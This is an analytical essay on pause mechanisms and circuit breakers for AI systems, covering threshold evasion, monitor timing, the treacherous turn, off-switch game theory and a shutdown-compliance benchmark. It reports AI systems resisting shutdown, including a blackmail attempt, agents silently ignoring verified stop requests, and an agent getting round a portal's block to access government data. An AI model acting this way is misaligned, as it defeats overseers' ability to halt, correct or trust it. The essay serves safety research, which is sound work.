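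The limit does not prevent harm outside the quantity it measures, just as the market-wide breaker did not prevent Knight Capital's losses. For example, a limit on the number of payments does not restrict their size. Designers can add triggers for other quantities, but each one causes its own false halts, and together they cover only the harms that someone thought of.

A limit on the number of actions also fails when one small action is enough to cause the harm. Sending a file of passwords to the wrong person takes only one message, and any limit that permits useful work would allow that. To prevent this kind of harm, the operator needs to block the particular action or require a person's approval for it.

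The third failure is human inattention. The 250 hours in the example help only if somebody uses them to look. Knight's staff left its warning emails largely unread, and a breaker that never trips gives people even less reason to check.

In the example, a few random checks could find harmful work early. A system working just under the trigger of 100 would have about 40 harmful units in every 100. If a reviewer examined one random unit an hour, the chance of picking a harmful one would be about 40% each hour and more than 99% over ten hours. The system would then still have 240 hours of work left.

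This makes the large assumption that reviewers will recognise a harmful unit when they see it. A very capable system could do work whose purpose no reviewer understood, and then the extra hours would help much less.

### Limits on the running total

A cumulative limit counts activity over a longer period. It works because random variation partly cancels out over time, while a steady excess keeps adding up.

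In the example, ordinary work averages 1,440 units a day. If the hours vary independently, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 49, so a daily limit four standard deviations above the average would be about 1,636 units. This leaves room for 196 harmful units a day, whereas the hourly trigger of 100 leaves room for 960. Serious harm would now take 51 days and false halts would come about once in 86 years, so the daily limit is better than the hourly trigger on both measures.

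Real work doesn't fit the assumption of independent hours, because it has busy seasons and grows over time. If ordinary work rose by 10%, the same daily limit would cause a false halt about once a week. An operator could raise the limit to match recent activity, but a rule that did so automatically would allow any slow increase, whatever its cause. A person should have to find out why activity rose before raising the limit.

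Nor can a daily limit replace the hourly one, since it would let a system use most of the day's allowance within minutes.

The strictest version is a fixed budget that would let the system perform fewer than 10,000 units of any kind before a person reviewed its work. Even if every unit were harmful, the total could not reach 10,000 between reviews. Ordinary work alone would use up the budget in 167 hours, so a person would have to do a thorough review every week. The reviewer would also have to find and undo any harm, or it would carry over into the next week.

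### Secret and random thresholds

A system can run just below a threshold only if it knows where the threshold is, so operators could keep the threshold secret or change it at random.

In the 1997 model, Subrahmanyam found that adding a random element to the halting rule made halts harder for informed traders to predict and reduced the harm their strategic holding back did to small investors.

The worked example shows a further benefit of a hidden, random trigger. Suppose the breaker draws a new trigger every hour, with every value between 80 and 100 equally likely, and the AI system cannot see the draw. To rule out a halt, the system must stay below 80, so it needs 500 hours, as it would with a fixed trigger of 80. Running at 81 would carry a 5% risk of a halt each hour, which would make a halt almost certain over the hundreds of hours required.

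Ordinary work would trip the random trigger about once every 236 hours, or ten days. A fixed trigger of 80 trips falsely once every 44 hours. So the random trigger slows the system as much as the stricter fixed one, with less than a fifth of the false halts.

This advantage depends on the system having something to lose from a halt. If the breaker resets after 15 minutes and nobody investigates, the system loses only 15 minutes and the random trigger does little to deter it. The system must also have no access to the draw, which is a computer security problem.

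A secret threshold that never changes gives weaker protection. Every halt, and every busy hour without one, is evidence of where the threshold lies, and the people who maintain it can leak it. Operators would have to keep changing it.

Secrecy also creates problems for everyone else. Customers who depend on an AI system cannot prepare for a halt at an unknown level, and outside experts cannot judge whether the level is sensible. China published its 7% threshold, so investors could plan around it and outsiders could criticise it, as they did. A reasonable compromise is to publish the range and the method of drawing from it, and keep only the current value secret. In the example, this does not help the system, because it already has to assume the lowest value.

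### Predicting drift that nobody planned

Speed limits cannot stop harm that takes one small act, but a monitor might notice the steps leading up to it. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested this idea in *SafetyDrift* on AI agents that leaked data without anyone intending it. In a typical case, an agent has to summarise customer feedback for colleagues and leaks data through steps that each look reasonable alone. It looks up customer records, reads emails with personal details, saves them to a file and sends out a message containing the raw data.

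Their monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The monitor then models the agent's movement between levels as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current one. An agent that enters "violated" cannot leave it, because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

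Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these chances from past runs. Across all tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had a 13% chance of moving to a violation at the next step. They calculated the risk over several steps by repeatedly multiplying the table of chances by itself. From "mild", the risk of a violation within five steps was 46% across all tasks. It was 85% in research and communication tasks, but under 5% from any level in system administration and in finding software faults, so the monitor uses a separate table for each kind of task. It intervenes when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

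The experiment used 357 runs of 40 simulated tasks, mostly office and technical work, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the agent. On 72 runs held out for testing, the monitor flagged 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the harmless runs. A second language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of harmless runs.

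These results are less impressive given the totals for the four kinds of task. All 100 research and communication runs ended in violations, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged every research and communication run and every data-handling run, and nothing else, would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set, with false alarms on 12% of harmless runs. That is about as good as the monitor's test score, without using any information about the agent's behaviour. The monitor may do more than identify risky kinds of task, but this experiment does not show it clearly.

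Another weakness is that some of the labeled violations may have been harmless. The software that assigned the labels could detect that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed the data first.

As in the worked example, lowering the monitor's threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Dhodapkar and Pishori found the best balance at a predicted risk of around 40% to 50%. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even at a fairly low false alarm rate. At the tested rate, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would get about 118 false alarms a day. If one more run a day were dangerous, the monitor would probably flag it, but staff would have to find it among the false alarms.

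For unplanned drift, a warning a few steps ahead could still be valuable, because the operator would have time to block the email or ask a person to approve it. But the monitor's probabilities come from agents that were doing their tasks normally and not trying to avoid it, much as trading records from before a circuit breaker come from traders with no halt to anticipate. The 94.7% therefore does not estimate how often the monitor would catch a strategic system. Testing it against such a system would require the measure used in industrial control, the worst damage possible without an alarm, which the experiment did not test.

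## Time the steps from first harm to halt

A trigger that measures the right thing is still no use if the halt comes too late. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was answering people who assumed that humans could always correct a machine they had built.

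Wiener granted that people might eventually work out why any machine behaves as it does. But a fast machine may finish its task long before they do, making their criticism useless. He compared this to a driver who runs into a wall before he can react and brake. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its owner.

Wiener also argued that people need timely information as well as a working off-switch. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot feel where his limbs are. In the same way, if a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener's other example was a factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if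 the factory isn't especially fast, because the owner finds out too slowly.

### Response time and the deadline

Response time has three parts. Detection lasts from the first harmful act until a person or a monitor detects it, decision lasts from then until someone orders a halt, and execution lasts from the order until the system has stopped.

The deadline is the first irreversible step, after which a halt can no longer prevent the harm. A halt helps only if:

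detection + decision + execution < time from the first harmful act to the first irreversible step

Perez gives the example of an AI agent that sells a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations. Reversing the trades is slow and costly, and some losses remain.

Harm that builds up gradually involves many irreversible steps. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a halt after ten minutes would have prevented all but the first $100 million of its $460 million loss. When harm accumulates this way, the operator should apply the test to the point at which the total loss becomes unacceptable.

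Suppose a monitor detects a harmful act in 1 second, a person takes 10 minutes to decide, and the shutdown takes 30 seconds. The response time is 10 minutes and 31 seconds, and the decision accounts for 95% of it. If the AI system thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, those 10 minutes give it about as much thinking as a person could do in a week without sleep.

The factor of 1,000 is an assumption, and it applies only to how fast the system thinks. To act, it may still have to wait for a payment to clear or a file to copy, and these delays could leave it with much less than a week's worth of progress. But it would have ample time to plan its next step while the person was still reading the alert.

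Thirty seconds may also be too short an estimate for executing the halt. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes, and nobody suggested that the models were resisting.

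### How long people take to decide

People can take longer than ten minutes to decide to stop a machine. On the escalator near Boston, anyone could have pressed the stop button, but two riders pulled briefly at the trapped man and moved on. About twenty minutes passed before anyone called for help. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they suggest that preparation can help people decide much faster. Even in two minutes, the system in the example could do about 33 hours' worth of thinking.

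Trained professionals also hesitate to stop. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, if the approach is unstable (too fast or too high, for example). They do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. Pilots who carry on usually land safely, so they learn that carrying on works. Someone supervising an AI system could learn to carry on in the same way after seeing many harmless alarms. Perez notes that aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

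Perez also looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents under the same fixed instructions. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez settled their disagreements using a procedure he had written beforehand, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

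Of the 1,213 remaining incidents, 972 (about 80%) were not stopped. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it, as in the escalator incident. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but either the technology did not exist or nobody had the legal authority to require its use. Legal authority was usually what was missing, but in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems it was the technology. Of the 241 incidents that were stopped, a real-time technical cut-off stopped only 32. Stopping the rest depended on a decision by a company, an infrastructure provider, a government agency or a court.

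The 80% is not the failure rate of AI circuit breakers. Most entries concern deepfakes, misinformation, biased scoring and similar harms, and only about a tenth involve agentic systems. The database collects failures, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. Perez did not measure how long stops took, and he counted a withdrawal after a completed harm as no stop. For instance, a Silicon Valley shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days after one of them hit a small child, and that incident is among the 972.

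Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models' classifications matched in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. The split between unused and missing stops is therefore less reliable than the headline figure. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

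Still, 340 unused stops make the escalator case look less unusual. An operator who plans for a decision that takes ten minutes should also plan for the possibility that nobody makes one.

### What remains after automating the decision

If the monitor can trigger the halt by itself, the ten-minute delay disappears. The table shows how the example changes without that delay, and how it changes if the other delays are different.

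| Arrangement | Response time | Equivalent human thinking time at 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | 10 min 31 s | 7.3 days |
| Automatic decision | 31 s | 8.6 hours |
| Automatic decision, execution in 1 s | 2 s | 33 minutes |
| Automatic decision, but detection takes a day | 1 day 30 s | 2.7 years |

Automating the halt saves time even when people are ready and waiting. In March 2020, halting futures by hand took an extra minute.

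Automating the halt removes the person who takes ten minutes to decide but can also dismiss false alarms, so every false alarm stops the system. If the monitor raises one false alarm a day and each restart takes an hour, the system is idle about 4% of the time.

An automatic trigger can also miss harm that a person would have recognised. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that an automatic kill switch needs someone to foresee and specify the events that set it off. Agents working in new situations will often do things that nobody specified, and faster hardware doesn't solve this problem. Operators also can't count on undoing the damage afterwards, because an irreversible action may leave no safe earlier state to restore.

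One compromise is to halt first and let a person decide whether to restart. The reviewer's ten minutes of thought then come after the halt, so they no longer give the system time to act. If restarting is quick, one false alarm a day stops the system for about ten minutes, less than 1% of the day. This seems better wherever stopping is safe, but it would be dangerous for a process that must be shut down in a set order. It also requires a reviewer willing to keep the system off, and Perez notes that people who supervise machines tend to defer to them even when they are wrong.

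The operator can also allow more time to halt the system. Perez observes that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, so regulators limit its speed and its distance from other trains instead. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a waiting period before irreversible actions. If the operator holds every payment for 24 hours, a ten-minute decision is fast enough, provided someone notices the payment within the day.

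### Slow detection in the Medicare portal case

A monitor that tracks a simple quantity can realistically detect harm within one second, but harm that no monitor is set to look for takes far longer to detect. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the information, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

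The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. The harm was small compared with the disasters pause mechanisms are meant to prevent, but the delays were long. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

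| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It began the review after the July intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI had taken four days to trace that intrusion to its own agents. Without the intrusion, the Medicare access might have gone unnoticed for longer.

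The Australian government had not noticed either. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why. Albanese also said the portal had blocked the agent before it found a way around, so there were signs of trouble at the time. A monitor counting refused requests might have caught them, but it would probably also raise many false alarms, because ordinary software runs into refusals too.

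After OpenAI learned of the access, it took another four weeks to tell the agency. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and admits that it should have responded better.

The first account of the damage was also unreliable. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (Anews, 2026) reports that the company later said the model had accessed credentials and internal files. Anyone using that email to choose between a halt and a milder response would have had wrong information.

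A faster kill switch would have made no difference here. OpenAI could have stopped the agent in June but did not know what it was doing, and the agency whose portal was affected did not know there was anything to stop. The failure resembles Wiener's example of ataxia, in which the muscles are sound but the patient has no sensation from them. The published accounts describe an agent that was looking for answers rather than concealing its work. A system that did conceal its work could presumably stay undetected for longer.

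### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of such concealment the treacherous turn. A system has goals that conflict with those of its developers. If it revealed its goals while it was too weak to resist, the developers would retrain it or switch it off. So it cooperates while it becomes more capable, and turns against them only when they can no longer stop it.

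Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against this possibility. An aligned system would pass because it shares its developers' goals, but a hostile strategic system would also pass, to avoid being exposed. If both are equally likely to pass, the result is no evidence of which kind of system was tested.

The treacherous turn also defeats the timing test. The monitor in the example responds only after the first harmful act, and a strategic system can choose what that act will be. If the act is irreversible, a ten-minute response and a two-second response are both too late. Automating the decision to halt therefore doesn't help if only harm triggers it.

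Bostrom's scenario requires a system to have lasting goals that conflict with its developers', hide them through every test, and judge correctly when it has become strong enough to act. A system that moves too early reveals itself while a halt still works, and less capable systems seem likely to make that mistake.

The incident record is little help in judging how likely a successful turn is. Perez found only two incidents among the 1,213 in which a system resisted being stopped: a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither looks much like a long-term plan. But Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, warns that a more capable system may attempt only what it expects to get away with. A drop in warning signs could therefore mean only that the danger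 has become harder to see.

### Preparation and its traces

A system can probably hide its goals more easily than its preparations for avoiding a halt. It might need computers outside its developer's control, money, or access to other organisations' networks. Getting these takes time and leaves records such as payments, logins and network traffic. If these records set off the trigger during the preparations, before the harm, the operator may have weeks to respond instead of seconds.

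The Medicare case partly supports this reply. The agent's actions left traces, and reviewers found them among billions of runs, but OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to find them. Detection on day 54 would leave six days to decide and halt if a plan needed 60 days of preparation, but a plan that needed only 50 days would already be complete.

So the reply succeeds only if the system cannot alter the records, its preparations look different from ordinary work, and someone understands the traces and acts before the preparations are finished. The monitor that Dhodapkar and Pishori tested warned of data leaks several steps ahead, but the agents it watched were not trying to look normal.

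A plan with more steps also gives reviewers more chances to catch it. Suppose a plan requires five separate acts of preparation, and reviewers have a 20% chance of recognising each one in time. Their chance of catching at least one is 67%. If the system disguises its work and cuts the chance per act to 2%, the total falls to about 10%. Both figures assume that the chances are independent, which overstates the reviewers' chances, because a disguise that works once will often work again.

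A system that prepares only by thinking leaves no payment or login records. Developers can read the reasoning that some models write out before they act, but Perez reports that researchers consider this source of evidence fragile and think it may disappear.

The reply is also weak when a system's ordinary job already gives it what it needs. An agent that administers a company's servers has passwords and computing power from its first day, and using them attracts no attention. Perez cites the standard security advice to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. This limits the damage from mistakes, and it would also force a strategic system to acquire any other access it needed. A monitor could then detect each attempt before the harm began.

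## Check whether the halt holds when the system has reason to resist

Even if a monitor detects dangerous preparations in time and someone promptly orders a halt, the system still has to stop. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) points out that if a strategic system can interfere with its off-switch, whether it stops will depend on what it wants, or at least what it acts as if it wants, as well as on what people want.

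### Why almost any goal favours staying on

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restates his argument that even a robot that doesn't care whether it lives or dies must avoid death if dying would keep it from its goal.

Suppose a system needs 30 days to finish a task, and each day there is a 1% chance that its operators switch it off for good. It has about a 74% chance of finishing. If it could disable the off-switch without risk, it would always finish. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or stealing money.

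Operators can change the result by watching the switch and permanently shutting down the system if they catch it trying to disable the switch. If they have a 30% chance of catching it, tampering lowers its chance of finishing to 70%, so it does better to leave the switch alone. If they have only a 10% chance, tampering raises its chance of finishing to 90%. A more capable successor would presumably be harder to catch, so the same switch may not be safe with it.

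Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on alignment, adds the condition that the system must understand the world well enough to see that a shutdown would leave its goals unmet.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that much follows from the general argument. A system may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want, which would give it a reason not to resist them. A catastrophe that people would use a shutdown to prevent would also make many goals harder to achieve.

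Some researchers have tried to formalize the argument. Thorstad describes a 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any set of values that would have produced ideal behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation, most of those sets of values favour staying on, because shutdown leads to a single final state while staying on can lead to many different states. Thorstad rejects the assumption. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. It could similarly learn to honour unfamiliar shutdown requests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to theorems by Turner and colleagues, arguing that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of how it will behave with the values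 it has.

These objections weaken any claim that resistance is nearly certain. But someone who has to rely on a halt would still need evidence that this particular system respects human wishes, and that this respect outweighs whatever the system gains by continuing.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a system would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

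Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). The robot does better by keeping the switch working because the human knows something it doesn't.

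The paper proves this in general. If the human always judges correctly, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and when it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, it does strictly better by deferring to the human.

If the human now makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, she allows a good action four times out of five, which adds 4.8, and a bad one once in five, which subtracts 0.8. Deferring is then worth 4, still more than acting.

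If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it no longer has a reason to defer. Acting yields 10, while deferring yields 8 on average because the human wrongly blocks a good action one time in five.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
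| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With these payoffs the rule is simple: the robot prefers deferring to acting only if the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. (The imperfect human in the paper is a little different, since she errs mostly when little is at stake.)

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch. A superintelligent system might come to judge adults similarly unfit to switch it off. If it were confident but wrong, the switch would fail when people needed it.

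Designers could make the robot less certain, but a robot that badly underestimates its knowledge is not very useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance. The game also assumes that the robot can learn more only from the human's decision. A robot that could learn about the human's wishes in other ways might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

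A more basic limitation is that the robot's payoff is defined as the benefit to the human. Suppose instead that the action is worth +10 to the robot whatever it does to her, and the other numbers stay the same. A human who judges correctly still stops the action 40% of the time, so deferring gives the robot 6 on average and acting gives it 10. Her judgement no longer carries any information about the robot's payoff. Uncertainty therefore protects the switch only if the system already aims at human interests.

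### Learners that ignore their interruptions

A system could also learn to avoid halts from experience alone. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* studies this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Outdoor work then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted the outdoor work more. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) states the requirement that interrupting a system must not teach it to avoid future interruptions.

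Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. They call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning, a standard method, is safely interruptible. Q-learning rates an action by the best move available afterwards, whether or not the robot makes that move, so a forced stop does not lower the rating. A similar method called Sarsa uses the move the robot actually makes next, so it needs a small modification. The paper also shows that an ideal learner, too demanding for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a highly intelligent system must resist being stopped.

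However, the proof for Q-learning assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible harm. The proof also holds only in the long run. At first, pressing the button must sometimes have no effect so that the learner can explore, and the button becomes fully reliable only over time. Finally, an agent built on a language model can know about shutdowns from its training text before anyone has interrupted it.

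### Thornley's theorems

Thornley considers an agent that understands its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. He assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways and that it doesn't object to tampering in itself.

According to his first theorem, an agent will try to prevent the button press if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers that. The second suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. To have neither, it would have to be neutral between stopping and continuing in many different situations, and an agent that can tell better outcomes from worse ones rarely is.

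Under the third theorem, an agent that cares about later results will sacrifice some now to control the button later, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more. An agent that cared only about today's work would give up none of it to keep running tomorrow, while one that valued the whole year equally might give up a month's work to protect the other eleven. Companies want patient agents because they are useful for long projects, but patience also makes them more willing to resist a halt.

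Thornley's theorems show that a cooperative agent must break at least one of their conditions. He does not claim that such an agent is impossible, and he offers the theorems as a guide to where designers should look.

Thorstad thinks it is natural to give up the condition about tampering. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but also prefer to obey once someone asks it to stop. The request would be evidence that continuing is dangerous, as in the off-switch game. This is a fair reply for agents that care about human wishes, but the designer still has to build such an agent.

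Thornley later proposed an agent that has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, and compares only outcomes that take the same time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats such gaps in an agent's preferences as necessary for safety. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have preferences like these while collecting coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose nearly at random between shorter and longer runs, and to collect almost as many coins as the time allowed.

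Thorstad objects that an agent with no preference for longer runs earns less. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. People who fear resistance may accept that loss, but a company that sells agents for long projects may not.

### A system whose main goal is to be shut down

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea, which earlier researchers had also explored, of making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second choice. Working is the best option for such a system while it cannot reach its off-switch, but if it becomes capable enough to reach the switch, it turns itself off.

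Conitzer would place the system inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the developers is enough to escape it, and the off-switch is just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, for instance, they could create a web page that shuts the system down when visited, and tell the system about it. Once the system could reach the open web, visiting that page would be the quickest way to achieve its goal.

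This is in effect a circuit breaker triggered by capability. In principle it also removes the problem of a system staying just below the threshold, because this system has an incentive to trip the breaker.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous system, but the proof needs four strong assumptions:

1. Every dangerous ability comes with a way out of the inner sandbox.
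2. Before building a dangerous system, developers test one that can escape the inner sandbox but is not yet dangerous.
3. That system escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The weak point of a system designed to want shutdown is the goal itself. Training could produce a system that appears to want shutdown in every test but wants something else outside them. Even a genuine wish for shutdown could cause harm. The system might first create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or spend months arranging the world to suit its plan. It would also have a reason to frighten its operators into switching it off. Giving a system exactly the right version of this goal would require solving an important part of the alignment problem.

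The fourth assumption is doubtful for commercial reasons. Each time the system shuts itself down, the product stops working, and the developers have a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer acknowledges this and recommends the scheme only as an addition to other safeguards. In that role, it may help even if the developers overlook some dangerous abilities, because the system might first gain one they did foresee.

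### How often current models fail to stop

Theories about idealised agents cannot predict how often a real agent will refuse to halt. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal rates of seven recent models from American and Chinese developers.

The researchers cut off recordings of AI agents working on software tasks and inserted a request to stop. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair; Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The 63,000 tests covered 50 tasks from each source, six kinds of request and ten cutoff points.

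Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the SWE-chat tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any setting, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that anyone can download, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

Some agents kept working after the signature check confirmed the stop request. These cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. When agents gave a reason, they often wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished, or that the request looked suspicious. Others misread the request. One agent was told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, and it decided to hurry and finish before the budget ran out. On SWE-chat, almost a fifth of the failures came from agents that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion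 than resistance.

The failure rate also depended on where in the recording the request came, but the pattern differed between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end, as more agents claimed to be almost done. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.

The team also sent plain requests that the agents could not check. In a third set of runs, it hid a false request to stop in files and data that the agents read while working. If an agent stopped because of one of these, that counted as a false halt. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

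| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

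Without the signature check, agents that obeyed genuine stop requests often obeyed false ones too. Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request and most of the false ones. Fable ignored almost all the false requests, but it also ignored 23% of the genuine ones. With a signature check available, Fable obeyed every genuine request. An authenticated stop channel therefore looks well worth having, but the experiment does not show how much it would reduce false halts, because the team planted false requests only in runs without the check.

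Across both standard tests, 77% of the failures without a signature check were silent, meaning the agent carried on without refusing or postponing. An operator who looked only for refusals would miss most of them.

These rates are probably weak evidence of how a strategic system would behave. The agents were pursuing tasks from a user, not goals of their own, and none had a chance to prevent the request from being sent. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. They also found that two other AI models, acting as judges, could easily recognise the two standard tests as tests, although the SWE-chat conversations looked about as natural as real use. A system that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would therefore do well on the two standard tests.

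Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 tried to blackmail a fictional supervisor into cancelling a planned shutdown. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but he does not accept that this shows they would resist when continuing meant catastrophe. In a different test, some models had kept working past a shutdown notice. A Google DeepMind team eliminated this behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply.

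Instructions are still a poor basis for an emergency halt. At a failure rate of 3.6%, about one request in 28 fails, even without an opponent.

### A halt outside the model

One halt in the experiment did not depend on the agents. Biyani and colleagues blocked the task commands that agents proposed, so the agents that kept working changed nothing.

A language model by itself only produces output, usually text. Ordinary software reads the output and runs the command, sends the message or makes the payment, using passwords and network connections that someone has granted. The model may ignore an instruction to stop, but a halt outside the model does not need its agreement because it acts on the surrounding software and hardware. Such a halt can block further commands, cancel the passwords, disconnect the network or cut the power.

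*Human Control* (2023) defines the shutdown problem mathematically, using one variable for the agent's decision to obey and another for whether the system, including any other agents working under it, has in fact shut down. The pause mechanism has to ensure that this whole system shuts down.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disconnection a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, if the model runs on known infrastructure. Disconnection may not be enough once the activity involves several systems or people have acted on the model's output.

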